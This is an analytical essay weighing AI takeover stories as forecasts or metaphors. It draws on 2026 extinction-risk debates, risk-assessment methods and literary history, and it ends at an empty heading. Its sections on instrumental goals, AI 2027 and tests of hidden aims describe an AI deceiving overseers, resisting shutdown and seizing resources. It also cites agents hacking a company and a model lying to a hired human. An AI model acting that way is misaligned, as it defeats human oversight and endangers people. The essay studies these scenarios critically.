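# Is the AI Takeover Story a Risk Assessment or a Metaphor?

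## The takeover story and the two ways of reading it

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humanity survives. Playwrights, film-makers, philosophers and AI researchers have told stories that end this way. Some readers take these stories as accounts of something that could happen, and others take them as metaphors for existing disputes about labour, capitalism, religion and human control.

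The disagreement reached a wide audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training language models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him in a post quoted in the CBS News article *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

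Both men were talking about systems that do not exist yet. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no extinction risk because they cannot outsmart people on that scale, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Hubinger called the risk from today's models low, and Financial Express's *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that his figure was a personal view that Anthropic has not adopted.

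His number also concerns extinction, which overlaps with takeover but isn't the same, since people could lose control for good and go on living. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, distinguished the two. He expects permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without better safeguards, and adds that most people "could" then die. Conversely, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes people using AI to design biological weapons among the feared paths. Such weapons might kill everyone without any machine taking charge.

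Many of the replies treated the warning as a story rather than a finding. The technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, compared it to the plot of a blockbuster science fiction film. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called it a story that the AI industry itself had imposed. A columnist at Talking Points Memo, in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, objected to the number instead, accusing people at the labs of assigning probabilities to things they have no framework for estimating. The columnist still thought "they're just trying to scare us" was too easy an answer, and quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought Coxon's account exaggerated the timing but was still plausible.

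### The literal and the metaphorical reading

On the literal reading, a takeover story describes a possible future and should be judged by how likely that future is. On the metaphorical reading, the story is about present values, fears or interests. Amanda Gefter's essay in Quanta Magazine, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), summarizes the metaphorical reading in a sentence under the title: tales of AI that wants to survive, grab resources and manipulate people "say more about us than they do about language models".

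Someone can reject the forecast without reading it as a metaphor. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) is deeply sceptical of AI doom, but he treats it as a literal claim about the world, argues that it is wrong, and thinks the probability very low. Critics often mix treating the story as metaphor or fiction with disputing the forecast. James Ball (2025), reviewing the case for alarm in *The end is nigh*, offered readers a verdict of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". The first complaint is about genre. The other two are that the literal claim is badly supported, and they would need the same kind of answer if the story had no precedent in fiction.

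### Allegory, thought experiment, scenario, forecast

Part of the confusion comes from the word "story", which covers at least four different things.

An allegory tells a story about one thing to make a point about another. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), manufactured workers rise up and kill every human but one, and audiences have long taken the workers to stand for human labourers. Read this way, the play would be no weaker if such robots could never be built. A columnist in TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* argues that the best science fiction writers since Mary Shelley have really been asking whether we are artificial, driven by forces we do not understand.

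The best-known thought experiment here is the paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. An AI with the single goal of producing paperclips becomes so capable that it turns everything within reach, including people, to that use. The case is supposed to show that a harmless-looking goal combined with great ability can be lethal, not to predict death by paperclips. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker objects that such cases confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and that they assume a system that pursues one goal to the point of mania. The second objection is stronger. The paperclip machine has no desire to dominate anybody and takes control only because control yields more paperclips. But if real systems balance many goals and constraints, as most human institutions do, the case may leave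 out what would keep them safe.

A scenario is a sequence of events leading to an outcome, described for analysis and not necessarily as a prediction. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most widely discussed. In one of its two endings, as Pinker recounts, a superintelligent system waits until its makers believe they have solved the problem of controlling it. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons because the remaining humans are in the way. Such a scenario can be plausible, meaning that each step could happen given what is known, and still be improbable. If ten steps each have an 80% chance once the step before has happened, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%. A risk assessment is a statement of what can go wrong, how likely it is and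 how bad it would be, and a scenario has to pass further tests before it counts as one.

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an outcome. Hubinger's post is a forecast with almost no scenario. The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, relaying the BBC in *„Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%“*, noted that the post did not explain in any detail how AI would bring about the end of humanity. As one person's estimate, it is also weaker evidence than a survey of many experts, and Axios observes that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside the lab hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft.

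One text can serve as more than one of these. *AI 2027* was presented as a forecast, with 2027 as the single most likely year and medians somewhat later. Pinker says that its doomsday is "not just a thought experiment", and cites as evidence the odds of human extinction by AI given by one of its co-authors, the blogger Scott Alexander. At different times, Alexander has put them between one in five and one in three. Those odds cover extinction by every route, so the particular ending with the factories on the icecaps must be less likely, since every added detail also has to come true. A reader therefore has no reason to lower Alexander's odds because the ending seems far-fetched, or to raise them because it is gripping.

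### What researchers mean by a takeover

Three ideas do most of the work in the literal version.

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. The term has no precise boundary, and Pinker doubts that it describes anything coherent. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that newer models are better than older ones at practically everything, that the same process will produce the next ones, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of the human level. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in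 which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores. This is decent evidence that machine abilities rise together, but it does not address Pinker's point about experiment or settle what a very able system would do.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. It can happen because engineers train modern systems rather than writing aims into them directly. They adjust a system repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, and more than one set of aims can produce the same good scores. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, "You don't get what you train for." His host, Spencer Greenberg, compared this to evolution. Natural selection gave humans a taste for rich food because that taste kept their ancestors alive, but humans later learned to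 manufacture rich food in quantities that shorten their lives. The comparison is imperfect because evolution had no engineer who could notice the problem and try again.

An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any final aim. Suppose a system's final aim is to cut a company's shipping costs. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so staying on is useful. It would also help to have more money and computing power, and to stop anyone who might give it a different aim. The same holds if the final aim is curing a disease, and none of it requires a survival instinct. The argument does need a system that plans well ahead and holds to its aim fairly steadily, and it shows only that power would be useful, not that seizing it would be worth the risk. A system that its operators can easily catch and correct might do better by behaving, so the argument is strongest when applied to superintelligence.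 The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the optimists' reply that even a very powerful AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world, where people could crack down on it.

Together, these ideas describe a machine unlike the malicious one in films, which hates its makers, resents its servitude or wants to rule. The researchers' machine is indifferent to people and harms them because they are in the way of its aim or made of something it can use. Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that those who fear extinction have long argued that malice is unnecessary. In the *AI 2027* ending, too, the system kills people because they have become an obstacle. Marx's summary, in which a superintelligence "might turn against its creators" and try to "wipe us out or enslave us", is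 closer to the film version.

The difference matters for the metaphorical reading. A critic may say that the story is projection, meaning that people attribute their own traits to machines without noticing. That is a fair suspicion if the machine craves power the way a dictator does, but if the machine is indifferent, the critic has to find some other human trait that the story's inventors have projected onto it.

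### A weak claim and a strong claim

Calling the takeover story a metaphor can mean two things. The weak claim is that takeover stories express their tellers' values, meaning what they admire, fear or want. The strong claim is that the stories only express these values.

A literal reader can easily accept the whole of the weak claim, as Richard Sherwin does in *Which AI Myth Will We Embrace?*. He reads the industry's talk as a myth in which an all-powerful AI god delivers humanity to utopia, and he suspects that the myth is a pretext for pursuing markets and power. He also writes that the dangers of out-of-control AI are real, because people have already witnessed them, and cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He argues that the myth itself helps cause the danger, because a culture that greets AI as a godsend will take fewer precautions.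 If he is right, studying what the story expresses is part of estimating the risk.

The strong claim includes a denial that the takeover story describes something that can happen, and that denial needs its own evidence. A critic might prove that a given story expresses its author's contempt for managers or longing for a god. This would be more evidence for the weak claim but not for the strong one, since the author might have those feelings and still be describing something that can happen.

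Facts about machines would bear directly on the literal reading. Another column, TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, argues that large language models cannot decide to wipe out humanity because they have no mind, no memory and no model of the world, and cannot reason. If all that were true and bound to stay true, the literal reading would be hard to defend. But these are technical and philosophical claims, and literary criticism cannot help a reader assess them. They are also hard to reconcile with the systems Singal describes, which write software and direct subordinate agents. Nor does the indifferent machine need a mind in the full sense, just as a chess program can beat people without wishing to win.

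How the story responds to facts would also count as evidence. If its tellers kept the same plot whatever the machines did, that would suggest that something other than the machines was shaping it. Gefter gives a good example. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had failed a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, gone online, hired a human to solve it and lied about having a vision impairment. Gefter calls this retelling "wildly misleading" and refers readers to the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment. On her account, the retelling followed the familiar plot rather than the record. The example counts against Harari's anecdote and anyone who relies on it, but an argument from instrumental goals does not depend on that anecdote.

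The strong claim, on the other hand, would become less plausible each time a system did what the stories describe without being told to, especially if this behaviour grew more common as systems became more capable.

### Judging a claim by where it came from

Many arguments for the strong claim skip this work and focus on who is telling the story. *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) states in its summary that the death of humanity "is not coming" and that "[e]veryone selling you that story is selling you something". If the second statement is the reason for believing the first, the argument commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it.

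Suppose a roofer knocks at the door and says the roof is about to leak. He will earn money if the owner believes him, so the owner has good reason to want a second opinion. Someone has to inspect the roof, because neither the roofer's financial interest nor his expertise shows whether it will leak.

The fallacy can also apply to a whole tradition. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists fear of AI with earlier predictions of technological doom, including nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation, and remarks that civilisation is still here. The essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately. A record of false alarms is a legitimate reason to start out sceptical, but it is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction, and because some alarms may have come to nothing thanks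 to the people who heeded them. The optimists whom the Los Angeles Times describes make the second point themselves when they say that most doomsdays failed to arrive because people, governments and companies fixed problems as they emerged.

A claim's origins matter when readers have to take it on trust. Anyone can check the argument from instrumental goals line by line, so its source doesn't affect its strength. But Hubinger gave no calculation for his 10%, so readers are mostly relying on his judgement, and it is reasonable for them to ask what might bias it. According to Axios, Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging might be "PR and marketing", then wondered why anyone would want to say such a thing, and urged investors to stay away if those were the company's values.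 Coxon's case is harder to explain as a sales pitch. He told Axios, as Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

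## What a story must contain to count as a risk assessment

Hubinger gave a probability with almost no story, and most takeover stories come with no probability. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors would call both incomplete, because the standard definition of risk in their field includes a scenario and its probability.

### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, put the three parts of a risk assessment into a table. Each line holds a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x that it would do. The risk is the whole table, or in symbols a set of triplets:

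R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an online engineering textbook, gives students the same definition.

Every risk assessment contains stories. An engineer who writes "pipe break" in a risk table is telling a short story about something that may never happen. A takeover scenario can also be a story, but a risk assessment must give its probability and the damage it would cause. Kaplan and Garrick call a scenario with a damage figure and no probability a hazard. In their example, the ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, while crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one, because the ship is a safeguard. A takeover story without a probability describes a hazard but doesn't account for the safeguards that affect the size of the risk.

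People often define risk as probability multiplied by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick think this is misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a common mishap. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive has an expected toll of 8,300 deaths, and so does the certainty of killing 8,300. Multiplication also lets a storyteller offset almost any low probability by making the consequence large enough. Stating the two separately lets readers see how low the probability is.

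### Probabilities for something that has never happened

Nobody can find p for a takeover by counting past takeovers. Kaplan and Garrick deal with such cases by separating frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, from probability, which is a numerical measure of someone's confidence. They define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence a person has in drawing number 632 or lower from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Two people who agree on this scale can use it for a horse race or for an event that can happen only once. Aven (2010) describes the same convention, in which the probabilities in the triplet are subjective when the situation is unique. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a number of this kind. It means he is more confident that AI will kill everyone within a decade than he would be of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower.

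Some risk researchers reject this use of numbers. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* reports Stirling's 2007 argument that risk assessment without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes is irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading. Kaplan and Garrick take almost the opposite view. They define statistics as the science of handling data and probability as the science of handling the lack of data, so they treat a shortage of data as a reason to use probability.

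Their own method answers part of Stirling's complaint. They want an analyst who doesn't know how often something happens to give a spread of possible rates with a degree of confidence attached, such as 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than a certain value. A reader would learn more about the state of knowledge from an estimate of takeover risk that ran from 0.1% to 30% than from a single figure of 10%. But a range that wide can't settle most decisions, so Stirling's objection still has force, and an assessor who has nothing better should say so.

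### Plausible and probable

Much serious work on the future deliberately omits probabilities. In scenario planning, an organisation writes several contrasting accounts of the future and checks whether its strategy would work in each. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, describes a long-running dispute among practitioners. Some hold that managers should treat all the scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each, because scenarios are meant to get away from extrapolating trends. Others attach probabilities that openly include assumptions, imagination and expert judgement. Treating four scenarios as equally likely is only a planning convention and does not mean that each has a 25% chance, since the future may match none of them.

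Planners who avoid probability usually ask for plausibility. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013) treat plausibility as a standard of quality separate from probability, consistency and desirability. They consider a scenario plausible enough when there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable", which is a lower bar than probability.

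Safety engineers make a related distinction between worst-case and worst credible accidents. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, define a worst-case accident as the one with the most severe consequences that is physically possible, however unlikely. A worst credible accident is the most damaging one that an analyst finds plausible or reasonable to believe. Many arguments about AI takeover are about whether it is credible or merely physically possible. Few critics claim that it is physically impossible, and most people who worry about it want to show more than that it could happen.

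Ramirez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, survey the history of both words and argue that planners should look for ways to combine them instead of treating them as rivals. One sensible way is to use plausibility to choose which scenarios to assess, then estimate the probability of each.

Climate scientists have gone furthest in defending stories without numbers. They usually express uncertainty about the climate by running many computer models and reading the spread of results as a range of likelihoods. Shepherd (2017), in *Communicating uncertainty in circulation aspects of climate change*, objects that there is no obvious basis for treating a collection of models as a probability distribution. He adds that the approach tends to produce large uncertainty and low confidence for anything that depends on atmospheric circulation.

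Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) offer an alternative in *Storylines*. A storyline is a physically self-consistent account of past events or plausible future ones. Its writers assign it no probability beforehand and concentrate on what drives the events. For example, a researcher might work out how a past storm would develop in a warmer atmosphere. A World Climate Research Programme workshop report (WCRP, 2019) describes storylines as conditional on a set of assumptions and built from causal arguments. One reason Shepherd and colleagues give for using storylines is that they help researchers explore the boundaries of plausibility, and so guard against both false precision and surprise. Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues (2024) report in *Varieties of approaches to constructing Physical Climate Storylines* that climate researchers increasingly accept the method.

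Climate storylines are probably the best precedent for a takeover story that comes without a probability, since the scientists who use them prefer an honest narrative to a number they can't support. But a climate storyline has to obey well-tested physics, which rules out most of the sequences a writer could imagine. No comparable body of law covers the aims of machines that nobody has built, so requiring a takeover story to be consistent rules out much less. A storyline also supports only a conditional claim, that certain events would follow if certain conditions held. That can justify preparing for those events, but not putting their probability at 10%.

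### Long stories and many stories

Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the previous steps have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the story is unlikely even though each step is likely. Readers easily miss this. In some psychology experiments, adding detail made a story seem more likely, although it could only make the story less likely.

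The total is also very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. At 95% a step, the ten-step story has a 60% chance, against about 11% at the 80% used earlier. Two people who disagree only mildly about every step can therefore reach very different totals. The same is true of calculations such as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's, which multiplies a short series of conditional probabilities.

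Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact chance of the whole story if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If someone estimates each step on its own, multiplying works only if the steps are independent, meaning that the success of one does not change the chance of another. Otherwise, ten steps at 90% each could all happen as much as 90% of the time, if they always succeed or fail together, or never, if a different step fails each time. The steps of a takeover story are unlikely to be independent. A system that could deceive its overseers would probably also be better than most at getting money or computers, which makes the later steps more likely than they look in isolation.

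Unlikely routes to a takeover can also add up to a serious danger. Suppose there are twenty independent routes, each with a 1% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one. Each route could be a ten-step story with a 63% chance at every step, which most readers would dismiss. A critic who proved one of them impossible would lower the total by less than one percentage point.

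The total risk also depends on how the routes are related. If each of the twenty routes has a 1% chance, the total is 20% if no two can happen together and 1% if they are all the same event under different names. The true total is probably between these, because many routes share a condition. Suppose every route requires someone to build superintelligence, which has a 10% chance, and each route then independently has a 10% chance. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the total is about 9%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 10%. Critics can therefore weaken the case much more by attacking the shared condition than by mocking one route. Pinker attacks the shared condition when he doubts that superintelligence is a coherent idea.

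A long list of routes proves little if its author has padded it. Kaplan and Garrick point out that a line such as "pipe break" stands for a category of breaks of different sizes, and they want categories that do not overlap, so that no event appears twice. An author can't list one engineered virus as twenty routes and claim 1% for each. For a very specific scenario, such as the ending of *AI 2027*, an assessor needs to know what wider class of events it represents and how likely that class is.

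Any list will miss some routes. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants, said they were worried about the accidents it had missed. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add a line to the table for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. They estimate that probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence always includes the fact that no scenario on that line has happened yet, because any that had would be listed separately.

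This evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching. If unforeseen accidents came on average once every 20 years, the chance of a century without any would be less than 1 in 100. If they came once a century, it would be more than a third. A quiet century therefore nearly rules out the higher rate but is only weak evidence against the lower one. Superintelligence has no operating record, so the absence of takeovers so far is weak evidence about it. The "other" line is therefore very uncertain, which justifies a wide range but not a high number.

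### An invented attack on Atlanta

American insurers already put figures on stories about events that have not happened. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the federal government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks, so the Treasury wants to know what an attack might cost. For an attack in 2025, the government would have paid 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible once losses across the industry passed $200 million, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

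*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 2024 request for data in which the Treasury described a car bomb going off at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 at a named street corner in Atlanta. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. A light wind from the southwest carries the contamination about ten kilometres across named districts of the city. The Treasury asked the larger insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' compensation claims.

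The date had already passed, and everyone who filled in the form knew that no such bomb had gone off, so nobody could take the text for a prediction. It was still useful because it was specific enough for insurers to look up which buildings and workers inside the cloud they covered. The exercise provides the consequence part of the triplet but not the probability, since the Treasury did not ask how likely the attack was or what premium would cover it.

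The programme keeps changing its scenario. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 TRIP Data Call Instructions* list a replacement scenario among the changes. Small insurers do not have to respond to it, according to PolicyRisk's *Insurers, Time to Report Your 2025 Terrorism Coverage Data to Treasury*. The 2026 report on the programme also models computer disasters, including a ransomware attack on an email provider.

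### Separating the writers from the assessors

Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this exercise to AI and add the missing probabilities. They start from the problem that analysts can't assign a probability to an event nobody has described. They also want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

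The paper's model sorts catastrophes into three classes: events people have observed, events they have imagined but not yet seen, and events that "God alone knows". Events move between classes in one direction only, toward being observed, as powered flight did when it went from imagined to real. Writing a new scenario moves an event from the unknown class to the imagined one, where someone can estimate it.

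In each round of the procedure, an agency, which could be a public body, a firm or a charity, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe. A separate community of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The underwriters also track real events and revise their estimates for those events. The agency combines the results and publishes them with the story, then starts on another story.

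In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to help design a nerve agent and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride. This is human misuse, not an AI takeover, but it shows how much detail the method requires.

The model includes a formula for what an analyst misses by not imagining anything. Let λ be the estimated number of events of some imagined kind per year, ξ the average loss from each, and π the share of that risk that the analyst would have noticed anyway. The error in the analyst's estimate of yearly losses is then:

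(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose the underwriters expect an imagined disaster to happen once in 200 years and cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who noticed only a fifth of this risk would underestimate the yearly loss by $400 million.

The formula proves less than it seems to because it measures error against the underwriters' own estimate rather than the truth. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no reality check" unless the catastrophe happens. They allow for mistaken loss estimates but assume the mistakes average out to zero, which would make the estimates noisier but not biased. That assumption fails if stories about AI lead people to systematically overestimate the danger.

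Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to be independent of each other, because someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe convincing is badly placed to judge how likely it is. Independent underwriters can approach the story sceptically and, if they see fit, give it a frequency close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues also consider what happens if both groups are too anxious. One frightening story could then raise the estimated losses enough for a regulator to ban or delay a technology, and an official who ignored the exercise might have made a better decision.

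The model works only if underwriters correct more strongly as the imagined calamity grows, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. The Atlanta bomb is a local event, and insurers have plenty of experience with damaged buildings and injured workers. They have no claims history for the loss of human control over the future. Their independence protects against an author's attachment to the story, but they would still lack the relevant knowledge, as everyone does.

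Carpenter and colleagues list further weaknesses. The model treats catastrophes as independent of earlier ones, but real ones may cluster or trigger one another, as when damage to a power grid spreads to financial markets. Scenario writers may keep producing events that are dramatic or resemble stories they already know. A misaligned AI might also choose harmful actions that people had not imagined, which would be a reason to keep some scenarios private. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that a horrific scenario should not by itself justify the most restrictive rules, since any fair assessment would include how people would respond.

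They also leave the unknown class out of their running estimate, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this is dangerous because people who work hard at imagining disasters may become too confident that they have covered most of them. Kaplan and Garrick would list the unknown class as a separate entry and assign it a number.

### What would prove the claim wrong

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has a more basic complaint. She told reporters in September 2026, in comments that Vesti.bg carried, that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims, or the claims resemble religious arguments.

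A forecast of extinction does badly by this standard. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score Hubinger's forecast. His figure implies a chance of a little under 90% that humanity will be alive ten years from now. Survival would therefore do little to show whether 10% had been too high, although it would count heavily against someone who had put the risk at 90%.

The best reply is that people can test a prediction of an unprecedented event only by checking the steps that would lead up to it. Reactor engineers had the same difficulty because they could not wait for a series of meltdowns. They drew up fault trees and event trees, diagrams of how small failures combine into large ones, and used failure rates for individual components. Kaplan and Garrick note that those rates were uncertain too. The final figure was still an estimate, but people could check the parts of the calculation.

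Khlaaf and other critics have named some parts of a takeover that people could check. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions. The order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, or it collapses. He adds that laws and supply chain controls already make chemical weapons hard to build, even though the designs are online. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities are physically cut off from the public internet, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, had to get in on a USB stick.

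Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, replies that a superintelligent system could trick or persuade a person into doing the physical work. Researchers can partly investigate this disagreement between Xing and Larsen by measuring how far AI systems get with laboratory work and how well they deceive people. Repeated failure would lower the estimated probability of that route.

Soares thinks the details of the takeover story hardly matter. He argues that an AI that could improve itself without human help would find strategies beyond human imagination. Xing calls this sort of argument hand-waving. He accepts it in conversation, or perhaps in a debate, but for laws and regulation he wants a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

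Each of them is partly right. A novice can reasonably expect to lose to a chess champion without predicting a single move, so Soares does not have to describe the method in order to fear the result. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, he may include a line for "other" scenarios. But the novice's expectation rests on the champion's record of beating novices, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Claiming that the scenarios on that line are unimaginable does not support the probability Soares assigns to it, so he has to support it in some other way.

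In tests of the early steps, a system that was hiding its aims might behave perfectly, so good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Someone who took this too far could treat good behaviour as proof of deceit while still counting bad behaviour as proof of danger, and then no result would ever lower their estimate of the risk. Assessors can avoid this by saying in advance which results would reassure them.

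### Six tests

These sources suggest six things that a takeover story must contain to count as a risk assessment. The list is original to this report and has no official standing, but each item is based on a source.

1. A mechanism for each step. The author explains who or what acts and why the next event follows. Xing's chain of physical evidence is one version of this demand, and the causal arguments behind climate storylines are another.
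2. Conditional probabilities or ranges. Each step needs a likelihood given the steps before it, with a range where knowledge is poor. This comes from the second element of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet and from their insistence on showing uncertainty.
3. A defined outcome and date. "Catastrophe" is too vague, since it could mean extinction or permanent loss of control. The underwriters in Carpenter and colleagues' scheme estimate a specific event over a stated period.
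4. Other routes and stopping points. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line covers the routes that the author has left out. Carpenter and colleagues ask for stories with at least one point at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. In the subway example, a suspicious request to the AI system could prompt the authorities to check laboratories or warn passengers.
5. Observations that would lower the estimate. This is Khlaaf's demand, applied to the early steps because nobody can usefully test the last one.
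6. Assessment by people other than the author. Carpenter and colleagues separate writers from underwriters for this purpose.

Hubinger's post passes the third test because it specifies extinction and a ten-year limit. It gives an overall probability but no steps. The Atlanta text has a mechanism, an outcome, a date and outside assessors for the losses, but no probability. *R.U.R.* is a play and was never meant to pass any of these tests.

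A story that fails all six tests could still come true, but readers can't use it to judge how likely the event is. The tests apply equally to reassuring stories. When critics of the Reactor Safety Study said that its list of accidents was incomplete, Kaplan and Garrick answered that any alternative to building reactors would need a risk analysis with the same gap. Someone who says that an AI takeover has almost no chance of happening is also estimating a probability, and needs to explain which steps would fail and why.

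## What literary and historical study shows about the story's origins

Some critics think that scientists took their forecasts from fiction like *R.U.R.*, which Čapek never meant to pass the six tests. The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that fear of AI as a threat to human existence began when mathematicians read novels literally. She says the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, were the first people in the field to speculate about superintelligent machines usurping humans. She writes that the source of their speculations "is fiction not science".

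Literary historians can examine such a claim in several ways. They can establish what a story meant to its author through close reading, the detailed study of the text's wording together with the author's comments on it. They can also establish who had read what by tracing citations, and which plots recur by surveying many works.

A story's origins do not establish what it contributes to a later argument. A scientist might offer a novel as evidence, use it to illustrate a point made on other grounds, or mention it as the source of the idea. One check is to remove the novel and see whether the argument loses a premise. If it doesn't, the novel was not serving as evidence, however much it inspired the scientist.

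### Butler's joke about machines

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of a remote country apply Darwin's theory of evolution to machines and come to fear that machines will take over. They destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Heffernan points out that they argue for several years about whether to spare one type of mangle, a device for pressing laundry, before ruling it dangerous.

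Butler had been working on the idea for nine years. He published the first version, *Darwin Among the Machines*, as a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. He began by describing the lever, the wedge and the pulley as primitive forms of "mechanical life", and invited readers to think seriously about humanity's prospects. He rewrote the piece for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel.

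Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought Samuel Butler was mocking Darwin, so he wrote to Darwin to explain. In the letter, which the Darwin Correspondence Project lists as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". In the novel he wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His unnamed target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the clergyman Joseph Butler defended religion by comparing it with the natural world. In the preface to the novel's second edition, Samuel Butler said he was surprised that no reviewer had spotted which book his "specious misuse of analogy" was aimed at, but he still declined to name it.

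The best-known early argument for a machine takeover was a deliberate example of bad reasoning. The argument was that living things evolve and machines improve from one version to the next, so machines must be a kind of living thing that will overtake its makers. The error is to assume that because machines resemble living things in one respect, they resemble them in all respects. Victorian machines did not reproduce, so natural selection could not work on them.

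Butler's account of his intentions is good evidence because the letter and the preface agree, although he had a reason to reassure Darwin. But he took some of his thinking about machines seriously. In a 1901 preface he recalled a second newspaper article about machines, written from a different point of view, and said that this view had led him to a theory he believed "to be quite sound".

The idea also has scientific origins. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about machines and evolution, Asa Gray may have published the first analogy between biological and technological evolution in 1860. Over the next twenty years, at least three writers, including Butler, wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve, and about what they might mean for humanity. Butler was responding to a scientific theory published only a few years earlier. Heffernan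 contrasts fiction with science too sharply, since Butler's novel grew out of an argument about biology.

Anyone who cites *Erewhon* to support a forecast is relying on an argument that its author deliberately made unsound, though someone may still find better reasons for the same conclusion.

### Čapek's cheapest worker

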